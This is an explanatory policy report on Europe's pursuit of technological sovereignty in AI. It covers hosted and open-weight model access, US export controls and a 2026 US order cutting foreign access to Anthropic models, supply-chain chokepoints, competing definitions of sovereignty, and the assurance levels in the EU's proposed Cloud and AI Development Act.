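# Technological sovereignty in AI: Europe's policy, restricted access to models and the risk of an arms race

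## Frontier AI models, who supplies them and how access can be cut off

The debate over technological sovereignty in AI centres on what a region should do when a foreign government can withdraw the software that its companies and public services find most useful. Europe faced this problem on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to deny its two newest models to all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable them for every customer. A sensible response depends on what frontier models are, who makes them, and where someone can cut off the supply between the chip factory and the user's screen.

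### Models, weights and two kinds of access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and work through a physics problem. Because capability is judged against other available models, a model can stop being a frontier model within months when better ones appear.

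Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted repeatedly until the model's answers improve. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion weights, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in a footnote that the weights and the architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) together make up the entire working model. Anyone who has the file and enough computers is technically able to run the model without anyone else's permission.

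Most users have hosted access, which means they send questions over the internet to computers run by the developer or a partner cloud company and get answers back. The developer keeps the model's weights and can change the model, turn a customer away or end the service. Access can also end in the ordinary course of business. Anthropic commits to keeping its current top model, Claude Fable 5.2, available only until 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

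An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that users can run such a model privately, adapt it and count on it staying the same. It also says that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban a customer or withdraw the model, and that users can strip out its safeguards. Running a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro independently also requires very powerful machines.

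The distinction between the two kinds of access is not always clear. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October 2026 but did not publish the weights until 4 November. Until then, its users depended on Moonshot as much as Anthropic's customers depend on Anthropic. A company that rents an open-weight model from a cloud provider can also lose the service overnight, although it can still take the same model elsewhere.

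### Who supplies the strongest models

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in frontier AI models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In the firm's 17 November ranking (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. All three models are available only as hosted services.

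American companies also lead when models are ranked by popularity, though in a different order. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers from competing models. Meta was fourth, and Anthropic held the other six places in the top ten. The best Chinese model came 22nd, and no European developer was in the top ten.

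The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows by a day each day until the next strong open release. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case open models are further behind the labs' internal models.

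Other measurements put open models further behind. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet had its weights released, and the best models available to download were 26 points behind. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide, although the revision also changed the mix of tasks, which may account for some of the increase. On cyberattack skills, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models released in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October. A fair estimate of the lag is three months for overall ability and half a year for some of the skills governments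 worry about most.

### Export controls and "deemed exports"

The main legal tool for cutting off access is the export control, a limit on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Exporters usually need a licence, which the government can refuse or grant with conditions.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. Some controls apply to a published list of items, others to particular users or purposes. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a certain transaction now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a letter binds at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. US controls can also apply to chips and equipment that foreign companies make abroad using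 American technology.

BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a laboratory in California gives a file of controlled weights to an Iranian engineer in the same office, that is an export to Iran, just as sending the file to Tehran would be. The rule does not apply if the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, sharing the file with a French colleague would require a licence only if sending it to France would. Companies abroad can also be covered. A firm in Lyon that lawfully receives controlled American technology may need a "deemed re-export" licence before it shares the technology with an employee from a third country.

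The export rules fit weights fairly well, because weights can be handed over, but they fit hosted access badly, because the user sees only the model's answers and never its weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release of the model's technology, and notes that BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The best argument on the government's side is that access leaks some of what the weights contain, since somebody can put a huge number of questions to a model and train a new model on the answers, a process called distillation. That argument is hard to sustain, because the same rules do not treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein makes a narrower argument, under which certain dangerous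 answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, would themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but blocking every foreign user would need the further claim that the developer's filters do not work.

### Where supply can stop, layer by layer

An answer from a hosted model depends on many layers of suppliers. The lower layers, known as compute, are the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. As a rule, the closer a layer is to the user, the faster someone can cut it off.

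**Chip design and manufacture.** Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. The US government can stop sales by refusing export licences. The Netherlands and Japan can restrict exports of chip-making equipment and the servicing of machines already installed. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that the United States has few means of forcing the two countries to apply such restrictions as it would like. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, capped chip exports to most of the world. It exempted a small group of close allies but not Poland, Portugal or much of Eastern Europe, so it would have given some EU countries better access to chips than others.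 The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

If chip sales stop, the chips already installed keep working, and the harm builds over months and years as demand grows and nobody can add capacity.

**Data centres and power.** A data centre's host country has the most direct control over it, through permits, the grid and the courts. The United States also has its own need for allies' electricity. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that the country could bring enough power online at home without the supply available in allies such as Norway and Canada.

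A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits which customers foreign operators can serve without a licence, even with chips they bought lawfully. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world may need American authorisation if it uses covered chips to supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The requirement can also cover chips installed before a change of use. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) reports.

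A European data centre with a large Chinese tenant is a target of the US restrictions, but European customers are not. Conditions that follow a chip after its sale could in principle serve other purposes too, though their legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority.

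**Training.** The government of the developer's home country has the most power at this layer, and it can restrict people as well as machines. A control on weights would deny foreign employees of an American laboratory access until they had licences. Rozenshtein observes that these employees would include some of the researchers the laboratory would need to fix whatever worried the government. If training were interrupted, users abroad would lose the next model but keep the current one. The same holds for open weights. If Moonshot stopped publishing them, by choice or on Beijing's orders, every copy of Kimi already downloaded would still work, but at the current pace of development it would be noticeably out of date within a few months.

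**Hosting.** Cutting off hosting is by far the fastest way to end access to a model, because the developer only has to stop serving requests and nothing has to be shipped back or dismantled. The June order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Buying through another provider does little to reduce the risk. Claude Fable 5.2 is available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, but all four are American companies subject to the same orders. Whether the server is in Virginia or Frankfurt also matters little, as long as an American company controls the weights on it.

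**Applications.** Many organisations use a frontier model they didn't choose because it is built into a sales platform, coding tool or automated workflow they bought from another supplier. A cut at the hosting layer affects these products immediately. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told the law firm's clients to look for such indirect connections, including products that automatically adopt a developer's newest model. How long the outage lasts depends on preparation. An application that can send its requests to another model may be back within minutes, but a bank or hospital that has to validate the replacement first will take much longer.

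### Who decides in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, can amend a proposal, and normally both must approve it before it becomes law. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so Germany and Poland, for example, each decide which models their own intelligence services may use. The Commission can therefore propose common rules for how Europe buys and builds AI, but it cannot decide the most sensitive uses for them.

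## What technological sovereignty in AI means

The European Commission calls the goal behind its common rules technological sovereignty. *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) appeared on 3 June, nine days before the American order against Anthropic. It defines sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" the technologies that its economy, security and society depend on, while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. A strategic dependency is reliance on a foreign supplier that cannot be replaced quickly and whose loss would do serious harm.

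### Five aims in one definition

Developing AI, controlling it, scaling it, reducing dependencies and resisting interference are separate abilities, and a government can have some without the others. For example, a European laboratory that publishes a model's weights has developed the model but can no longer decide who uses it. A Dutch hospital can download a Chinese model's weights and fully control its own copy without having developed anything.

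Building more computing capacity can even increase Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the EU plans "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The more computing capacity Europe builds with American-designed chips, the more it stands to lose if the US government restricts their sale.

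Europe can reduce a dependency either by making the product itself or by buying from more countries. The Commission wants both progress towards a full European technology stack (every layer from chips to applications) and a wider range of trusted foreign suppliers. These two approaches compete for money and protect against different risks. If a ministry replaces three American suppliers with one European supplier, it becomes less exposed to US government decisions but more exposed to the bankruptcy of a single company.

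A foreign government could interfere by reading a user's data, ending the service, or influencing the model's answers. Encryption protects stored files from being read but doesn't keep a service running. If a ministry runs a downloaded model on its own machines, nobody can cut it off, but anything the developer trained into the model remains.

Because the Commission's definition does not rank its five aims, it can support opposite decisions. Suppose a health ministry must choose between a French model that runs on an American cloud and a Chinese open-weight model that runs on the ministry's own servers. An official could cite the aim of developing European technology to justify the French model, or the aim of keeping the service running to justify the Chinese one.

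### Self-sufficiency, autonomy, data residency and jurisdiction

Self-sufficiency means making everything at home. The Commission rejects isolation and protectionism, and its Joint Research Centre considers full self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic. The centre's *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), which the Commission cites for its definition, describes digital sovereignty as the capacity to act independently while staying open to the rest of the world. Still, "progressing towards a full European technology stack" is a move towards self-sufficiency, and the Commission's definition does not specify how far to go.

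Strategic autonomy is the wider ability to conduct foreign, security and economic policy without another power's permission. Technology is only one of its requirements, so a country could run all its own software and still need an ally's army to defend it.

Data residency refers to where data are stored. It is the easiest of these properties to check and advertise, because a customer can ask for the data centre's address. Jurisdiction refers to which government can give the supplier orders, which depends mainly on where the company and its parent are legally based. For example, a company can store a German customer's files in Germany and still be subject to orders from a court in Virginia.

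The Commission considers data residency too narrow a test of sovereignty. *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) reports its view that an agreement on transatlantic data transfers would not resolve the issue, because sovereignty also includes operational autonomy, the ability to keep a service working. The June order supports this view, since customers lost access to the models even though nobody's data was moved.

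### Where the term came from

In the sixteenth century the French philosopher Jean Bodin used "sovereignty" for a ruler's authority to make final decisions. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, trace how the word came to be applied to the internet. In the 1990s many enthusiasts expected computer networks to make states less important, and in 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments. China was the first country to respond with a doctrine, "cyber sovereignty", which it set out in a 2010 white paper. The term meant state control over the information that reaches Chinese citizens.

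Europe's idea of technological sovereignty owes more to fear of foreign surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked files on the agency's worldwide data collection. Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary at the time, recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the first reports wrongly described the agency as tapping directly into American companies' servers. President Obama then assured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which implied that it might well apply to everyone else. Angela Merkel called for a European internet. Deutsche Telekom proposed "Schengen routing", which would have kept traffic between European users on European lines, but the idea never won enough political support. The EU's Court of Justice later struck down two successive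 arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

Kerry sees the June order as a repeat of the Snowden affair, because in both cases Washington treated allies as adversaries and the allies began to look for alternatives. The comparison is fair about trust, but the remedies differ. Storing data in Europe was at least a partial answer to Europeans' fear in 2013 that Americans would read it, but it does not help if Americans withhold a service, which is what Europeans fear in 2026.

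By 2020 the term had spread so widely that Pohle and Thiel sorted its uses by whose self-determination each speaker meant. Some meant the state and the security of its infrastructure. Others, including the backers of Gaia-X, a 2019 Franco-German project to link small European cloud providers through a shared standard, meant the national economy. A third group, especially strong in Germany, meant individuals and their ability to understand and choose the technology they use. Pohle and Thiel concluded that digital sovereignty had become a way of making political demands more than a legal or organisational concept. They also warned that governments that build infrastructure in its name can gain new means of controlling their citizens.

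The philosopher Luciano Floridi offered a more workable account in *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* in the same year. He described sovereignty as legitimate controlling power, and control as the ability to influence something and correct it when it deviates. Control comes in degrees, and its holders can pool or transfer it. One of Floridi's examples is the British government's coronavirus app. In June 2020 ministers gave up on a centralised design that did not use Apple and Google's interface, and accepted that a future app would have to fit the companies' decentralised system. Britain had lost no legal authority over its territory, but it could not run a public health tool on its citizens' phones in the way it wanted. Floridi's explanation is that companies design and build digital technology while states decide what is legal, so companies set the speed of change and states can steer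 its direction.

*EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that sovereignty also consists in applying EU law to powerful foreign companies. This kind of sovereignty requires no European product, and the EU's data protection regulation is the standard example. But regulation works far better for stopping a company from doing something than for making it continue a service. The EU can fine an American developer for misusing data, but it has no comparable means of making that developer serve European customers when the US government forbids it.

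The EU member states' *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) equates digital sovereignty with the ability to act autonomously and choose freely, but a month later the Joint Research Centre found that the concept still lacked a clear, shared definition. The vagueness may suit those who use the term because, as *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* notes, it lets politicians of every party read their own priorities into it.

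### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues start from the claim that almost no country can be independent at every layer of AI. An AI system needs minerals, energy, chips, networks, data centres, data, models, applications and skilled people. At several of these layers a few companies or countries dominate, and others cannot copy them quickly. In chipmaking, copying can be slow even with the original maker's help. By the time all of TSMC's Arizona factories are running, their chips will be a generation behind those it makes in Taiwan, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026).

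Even the United States and China need things that other countries can withhold. Tanner and colleagues rank China among the leaders at every layer and the United States at every layer except physical inputs. Yet the United States imports nearly all the critical minerals it uses and relies on Taiwan for its most advanced chips. China mined about 60% of the world's rare earths in 2024 and has a near-monopoly on processing them, but Dutch and Japanese companies make the equipment it would need for leading-edge chips. The February report limited its claim to "almost any country", but Kerry wrote in July that no nation, including the United States and China, could develop AI entirely alone.

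The report therefore concludes that governments should aim for managed interdependence, which means accepting that they rely on others and arranging that reliance so that no single partner can do them great harm. It proposes four questions for governments to ask about each layer.

- Would a disruption here hold up everything else?
- Can the government improve its position within about three to five years?
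- Do real alternatives exist, or does one company or country dominate?
- Where reliance is unavoidable, can contracts, extra suppliers or technical design limit the damage?

A government with limited money would then spend it where the answers are most favourable, often on applications, and make sure it can switch suppliers in other areas.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes sovereignty in terms of agency, meaning a real capacity to choose under interdependence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* rejects the idea that autonomy requires full technological control. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) points out that under the stricter view, in which a state is sovereign only over what it can build and reproduce, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China qualify, so the term is of no use to other states.

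The argument for managed interdependence responds to a stricter view of sovereignty that has defenders, despite the objection that hardly anyone holds it. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Digital sovereignty requires autonomy and decentralisation* calls sovereignty "the opposite of dependency". The Commission, however, includes managing technological interdependence among its means.

A more serious objection is that interdependence protects a country only if its partner would also suffer from a break. Europe has ASML's machines, which the whole chip industry needs, but it has no comparable leverage over the companies that make frontier models. The Commission speaks of "asymmetric dependencies" for this reason. The advice to concentrate on applications has the same problem, because an application stops working when its underlying model does. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that users further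 down the supply chain inherit the risks of the layers above them.

Another reason to read the report with caution is that both institutes behind it, Brookings and CEPS, receive money from companies that would lose business if Europe decided to replace foreign suppliers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, and the first four also fund CEPS, Amazon through its cloud business. The institutes state that donations did not influence the findings, and the central claim is easy to check independently. The funding matters more for the report's judgements about emphasis, such as how much Europe should spend on replacing American clouds.

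Europe cannot be independent at every layer, but that is not a reason to give up on independence at one. Tanner and colleagues themselves want Europe to keep investing in foundation models over the medium to long term. They differ from the Commission mostly on how many layers Europe should try to supply for itself, and how soon.

### Four hard cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular systems, so the table shows who holds each layer in four arrangements a European buyer might consider.

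| Arrangement | Chips | Data centre | Weights | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company's data centre in Frankfurt | US design, already installed | German site, US owner | Depends on what the customer runs there | The US company |
| French model trained on US chips | US design, needed again for the next model | French firm's own or rented | French firm | The French firm and whoever hosts it |
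| Chinese open-weight model on a European server | Usually US design, already installed | European | European user has a copy | The European operator |
| US model under a long contract | Supplier's responsibility | Supplier's or its cloud partner's | US developer | The US developer |

The data centre in Frankfurt satisfies any rule on data residency. German authorities also have some control over it because they can inspect or close the site, but they cannot make the American owner keep its software working. LBC's *Europe moves towards tech sovereignty to 'protect citizens and defend interests'* quotes James Milnes, the founder of a British company that sells "sovereign AI", as saying that Microsoft's lawyer told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee to shield European data from US authorities. Milnes has a product to sell, but the point follows from a company's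 ordinary duty to obey the law of its home country.

This matters less if the customer rents the machines to run an open-weight model, because they can take a copy elsewhere. They can't do that with an American developer's closed model.

**The French model** meets the Commission's first aim because Europeans developed it. If the company keeps the weights and runs them on European machines, a US order would not stop the current version. But without new American chips, the company would struggle to train a competitive successor, and after a year or two its customers would still have access to the model, but it would be outdated. If the company instead rents computers from an American cloud provider, it would have to move the model quickly after a US order. A foreign buyer could also acquire the company.

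**The Chinese model on a European server** does worst on development and best on continuity. Its users depend on China only for the next version, and their data can stay in the building. China's remaining influence is on the model's output, which Chinese rules require developers to filter. Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan built its own model, TAIDE, partly as a counterweight to Chinese models that follow "core socialist" values. Users can retrain a model to remove a known bias, but finding an unknown one is much harder, and testing cannot prove that none is left. This hardly matters when the model translates invoices, but it clearly matters when a ministry uses it for briefing notes on Taiwan.

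**The American model under a long contract** gives the buyer the best model and protection against a price rise or the model's early retirement. But the contract doesn't bind the company's government. Anthropic's customers had contracts in June and still lost the two models. A hospital or bank in that position might recover fees or win damages, but it would still be without the model, and many commercial contracts excuse a supplier when the law forbids it to perform.

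By the Commission's definition, none of the four arrangements is fully sovereign. A European government that mainly fears a sudden cut-off gets better protection from running the Chinese model on its own server than from using the Frankfurt data centre. One that fears hidden influence has more reason to prefer the French model, and one that fears falling behind its competitors will want the American model for as long as it remains available. Because "is this sovereign?" is too vague a question, a buyer can instead ask who could stop the service or tamper with it, how fast, and how long a replacement would take.

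### Ownership and "sovereignty-washing"

European cloud companies accuse their American rivals of "sovereignty-washing", meaning they sell a service as sovereign when a foreign company still controls it. Silva (2026) reports in *Why "Made in Europe" Won't Fix AI's Deeper Problems* that the European companies want procurement rules to take account of where a supplier is headquartered. They grew more worried after the Commission awarded a sovereign cloud contract to a Google joint venture. The American companies call such rules discriminatory.

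American and European cloud providers both have money at stake in how sovereignty is defined. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold over 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. A narrow definition of a sovereign cloud, requiring European ownership and immunity from foreign law, would reserve public contracts for European providers. A broad one would also admit joint ventures with American firms. Gaia-X suffered from not having settled on either definition, and its chief executive later conceded that there was never a common definition of digital sovereignty, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*.

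Open-source advocates and civil society groups reply that ownership rules are not enough, and the hard cases support their argument. A Paris company with only French shareholders that resold access to an American frontier model would pass any ownership test, but it would have lost its product on 12 June. Under a 2024 partnership, the Emirati company G42 owns data centres that Microsoft runs, and Microsoft is responsible for the cloud services and compliance. The United Arab Emirates got its computing capacity but gave an American company much of the say over how to govern and secure it. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) finds a similar split in the "sovereign AI" that Washington offers its partners. They decide how to configure the systems, but the chips, models and cloud come from the United States or stay under its control.

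Ownership still matters because it largely decides which government can give a company orders. For this reason, the Netherlands blocked an American attempt to buy Solvinity, the company that operates the Dutch digital identity system. The sale would have given a foreign parent company the power to direct Solvinity's servers and software, even though neither would have changed on the day of the sale.

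The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act tries to test for control directly. Rikap and Stan (2026) object in *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?* that even at the Act's strictest level, a subsidiary partly owned by an American company can qualify if it keeps data, staff and infrastructure in Europe and can run independently of its parent. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a separation that exists on paper can fail under pressure. Making the subsidiary operate for some weeks without its parent's engineers, updates or login systems would show whether it can run independently. A European-owned supplier that depends on foreign software should have to pass the same test.

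### What other countries try to control

National programmes outside the EU institutions share the label "sovereign AI" and aim at different layers.

Britain mostly backs companies. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in British firms, and also offers them supercomputer time, research support and help bidding for government contracts. By June 2026 it had named its first beneficiaries, including Callosum, Ineffable and Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic is a London drug-discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, founded in 2021, so the unit evidently does not strictly require British ownership. The money could help Britain keep talent and young companies, but it would not replace an American model that became unavailable next month.

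South Korea seeks independence in AI models but accepts an American partner in one of its largest data centre projects. In 2025 its science ministry picked five teams to build Korean foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. The country is already strong in hardware because it makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and SK Hynix plans to spend about $12.9 billion on a plant for advanced chip packaging. Even so, the data centre project, at Ulsan, is a $5.1 billion venture between SK Group and Amazon's cloud business.

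India's government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, then worth some $1.25 billion. The mission organises national training data, provides publicly funded computing in India, and partners with companies to build foundation models. Its precedent is the India Stack, a set of public digital systems for identity, payments and documents on which private firms build services. Officials have played down the idea of competing directly with the big private developers. In this approach, control means that the state sets the terms on which others use the data and infrastructure.

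Switzerland's federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and its national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Along with the weights, they published the training code and documented the data, so outsiders can check how the model was made, which they can't do with a typical Chinese open-weight model. But the larger version has about a fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its developers trained it on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips.

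Singapore is perhaps the most candid about its limits. It put about $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, to give public services a model suited to the region rather than to compete with frontier models.

None of these five countries had a developer in the top ten of the Arena ranking in late November, so the programmes have not so far made them independent of American and Chinese laboratories. Most of the programmes have more modest aims, and they may already meet the needs of a Swiss researcher who has to know what went into a model, or a Singaporean office that needs a model with good Malay.

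### Whose sovereignty a European policy serves

The Commission's definition refers to "Europe's ability" without specifying who in Europe holds it. In 2020, Floridi asked whether Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel meant the sovereignty of France and Germany or that of the EU. He favoured dividing responsibility as with money and taxes, where many states share the euro but each keeps its own tax policy. For AI he leaned towards the EU level, partly because he feared that national programmes would become attempts to create national champions.

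MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025) reports that all 27 member states signed the Berlin Declaration, which is not legally binding. The declaration gives the ability to choose freely to both "the EU and its Member States", but their choices can conflict. In May 2026 Malta announced a partnership with OpenAI to give all its citizens access to ChatGPT, and Greece and Estonia had already brought ChatGPT into schools. These governments chose freely, but their choices deepened the dependence that the Commission wants to reduce. A common rule preventing such choices would have given the EU some control at the expense of Malta's own.

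The EU's own institutions are also inconsistent. In the week of the Commission's announcement, the European Parliament said it would replace Google with France's Qwant as its default search engine, yet it uses an Anthropic model to answer questions about its historical archive.

The burdens and benefits also fall unevenly across member states. Tanner and colleagues advise the EU to concentrate new computing centres where energy is cheap and research is strong, rather than spread them across all member states. This makes technical sense, but some taxpayers would be funding data centres in other countries. Similarly, a common preference for European models would mean Estonian schools supporting a company in Paris. ASML, Europe's strongest source of leverage, is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch would be the first to face any retaliation for using it.

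A shared policy can leave every EU member better off. Malta could never build a frontier model, but as part of a market of 27 countries it can bargain for terms that no supplier would offer it alone. However, a small state gains from this only if it can count on using what other members build. If a French laboratory ran short of computing capacity for its best model in a crisis, Malta would want to know whether its hospitals or French ministries would get access first. Without an agreement on this, a government in Malta or Estonia could reasonably see a European supplier as another foreign supplier, even though that government helped write the laws the supplier must follow.

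## What the European Commission wants and has proposed

On 3 June 2026, the Commission published a package of two proposed laws, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for the energy sector. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act matters most for AI. It would grade cloud services by how well they withstand foreign control, and public bodies, including national ministries, would have to buy services of the required grade.

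### The Commission's diagnosis

According to the European Commission, the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. It makes around 10% of the world's semiconductors and buys most of its cloud services from three American companies. The EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT products and services, according to the open-source strategy quoted in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

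These figures show how widespread the reliance is but not how dangerous it is. A ministry may be able to replace expensive office software within a year, while a cheap component may have only one maker. One of the Commission's examples is the chip shortage that followed a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The shortage disrupted European car production. The tensions behind it began when the Dutch government intervened in the company, which shows that taking control of a supplier can itself interrupt supply.

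The introduction to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the risks the Commission sees in foreign control of cloud services. A foreign state could sabotage a system or operate it remotely, read sensitive information, or use Europe's dependence to apply pressure through embargoes and sanctions. The Commission also criticises the "sovereign" versions of their services that cloud companies now sell in Europe, because they remain subject to foreign law and a foreign government could still disrupt them.

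The Commission also complains that Europe has too few data centres, and it wants to triple capacity within five to seven years. This aim can conflict with reducing dependence, because American companies could build much of the new capacity. The draft opens its new building zones to operators on non-discriminatory terms, and none of the criteria for a "strategic" data centre concerns the owner's nationality.

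### Chips, open source, energy and data centres

**Chips Act 2.0** would try to create customers for European chipmakers as well as help them build factories, which was the focus of the first Chips Act. The European Commission expects that demand for European semiconductors could double by 2040, with demand from data centres growing fastest. It wants publicly backed AI computing centres to buy European AI chips, and chip designers to work with industrial customers early on. Public buyers could also ask where the chips in critical infrastructure come from. The attention to demand is sensible, because a factory still needs customers after its subsidy runs out. However, the Act would do little for a European laboratory that lost access to American chips next year.

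**The open-source strategy** supports software whose code anyone can inspect, change and reuse. The Commission wants to concentrate on mature products and help their developers build viable businesses through accelerators and public contracts. It estimates the cost at €2 billion over seven years, less than 1% of what the EU spends on American IT in a single year. The Cloud and AI Development Act would add an "open source first" principle, but it would only require governments to encourage public bodies to use open-source components, taking security and cost into account.

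**The energy roadmap** covers data centres' electricity use and energy companies' use of AI. It relies on talks and voluntary commitments to get data centres to use cleaner power and adjust their consumption to the grid's needs. A separate regulation would rate data centres' environmental performance. The Commission also wants European firms to develop AI tools for the energy sector and train them on European data.

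The Cloud and AI Development Act contains the main measures on data centres. Any member state where companies are building capacity would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law entering into force. The authorities would carry out the common environmental and planning checks once for the whole zone, and decide on a developer's remaining permits within 12 months. But the zone-wide permit would not cover the connection to the electricity grid, so a developer could have every building permit and still be waiting for power. The grid is already a constraint in Ireland, one of Europe's main data centre locations, as the law firm William Fry points out in Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

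### The four assurance levels

The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for each level, all of which a service must meet to qualify. Mondaq reports that the Commission provisionally assumes about 70% of public-sector work would fall at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 1% at level 4, which leaves roughly 9% for level 3.

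| Level | Main requirements | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; infrastructure and customer data there | Yes | The provider, then a national authority |
| 2 | Staff and support also in the EU; protection against foreign access and disruption | Yes, with proof of insulation from its home state | Independent auditor, then a national authority |
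| 3 | EU ownership and control; staff with EU citizenship | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Independent auditor, then a national authority |
| 4 | As level 3, plus control over the software and a "high" security certificate | No | Independent auditor, then a national authority |

**Level 1** is mostly about location. Data can leave the EU only if the public body explicitly requests the transfer. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, since a government could use such flaws for spying.

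**Level 2** deals with foreign power over the provider. A company under foreign control must show it has legal, technical and organisational measures that prevent its home state from reading customers' data or disrupting the service. The home state must also be unable to make it enforce sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures, unless EU or national law accepts them. The provider must keep a complete list of its software components and must not let a foreign company train AI on data from the service. Mondaq reports that the industry regards this level as the turning point, because American law can require what the provider would have to prevent.

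**Level 3** replaces proof of insulation with a test of ownership and control. It also requires the staff who provide the service to be EU citizens. The American order of June also set a rule based on citizenship, but for the people using a service.

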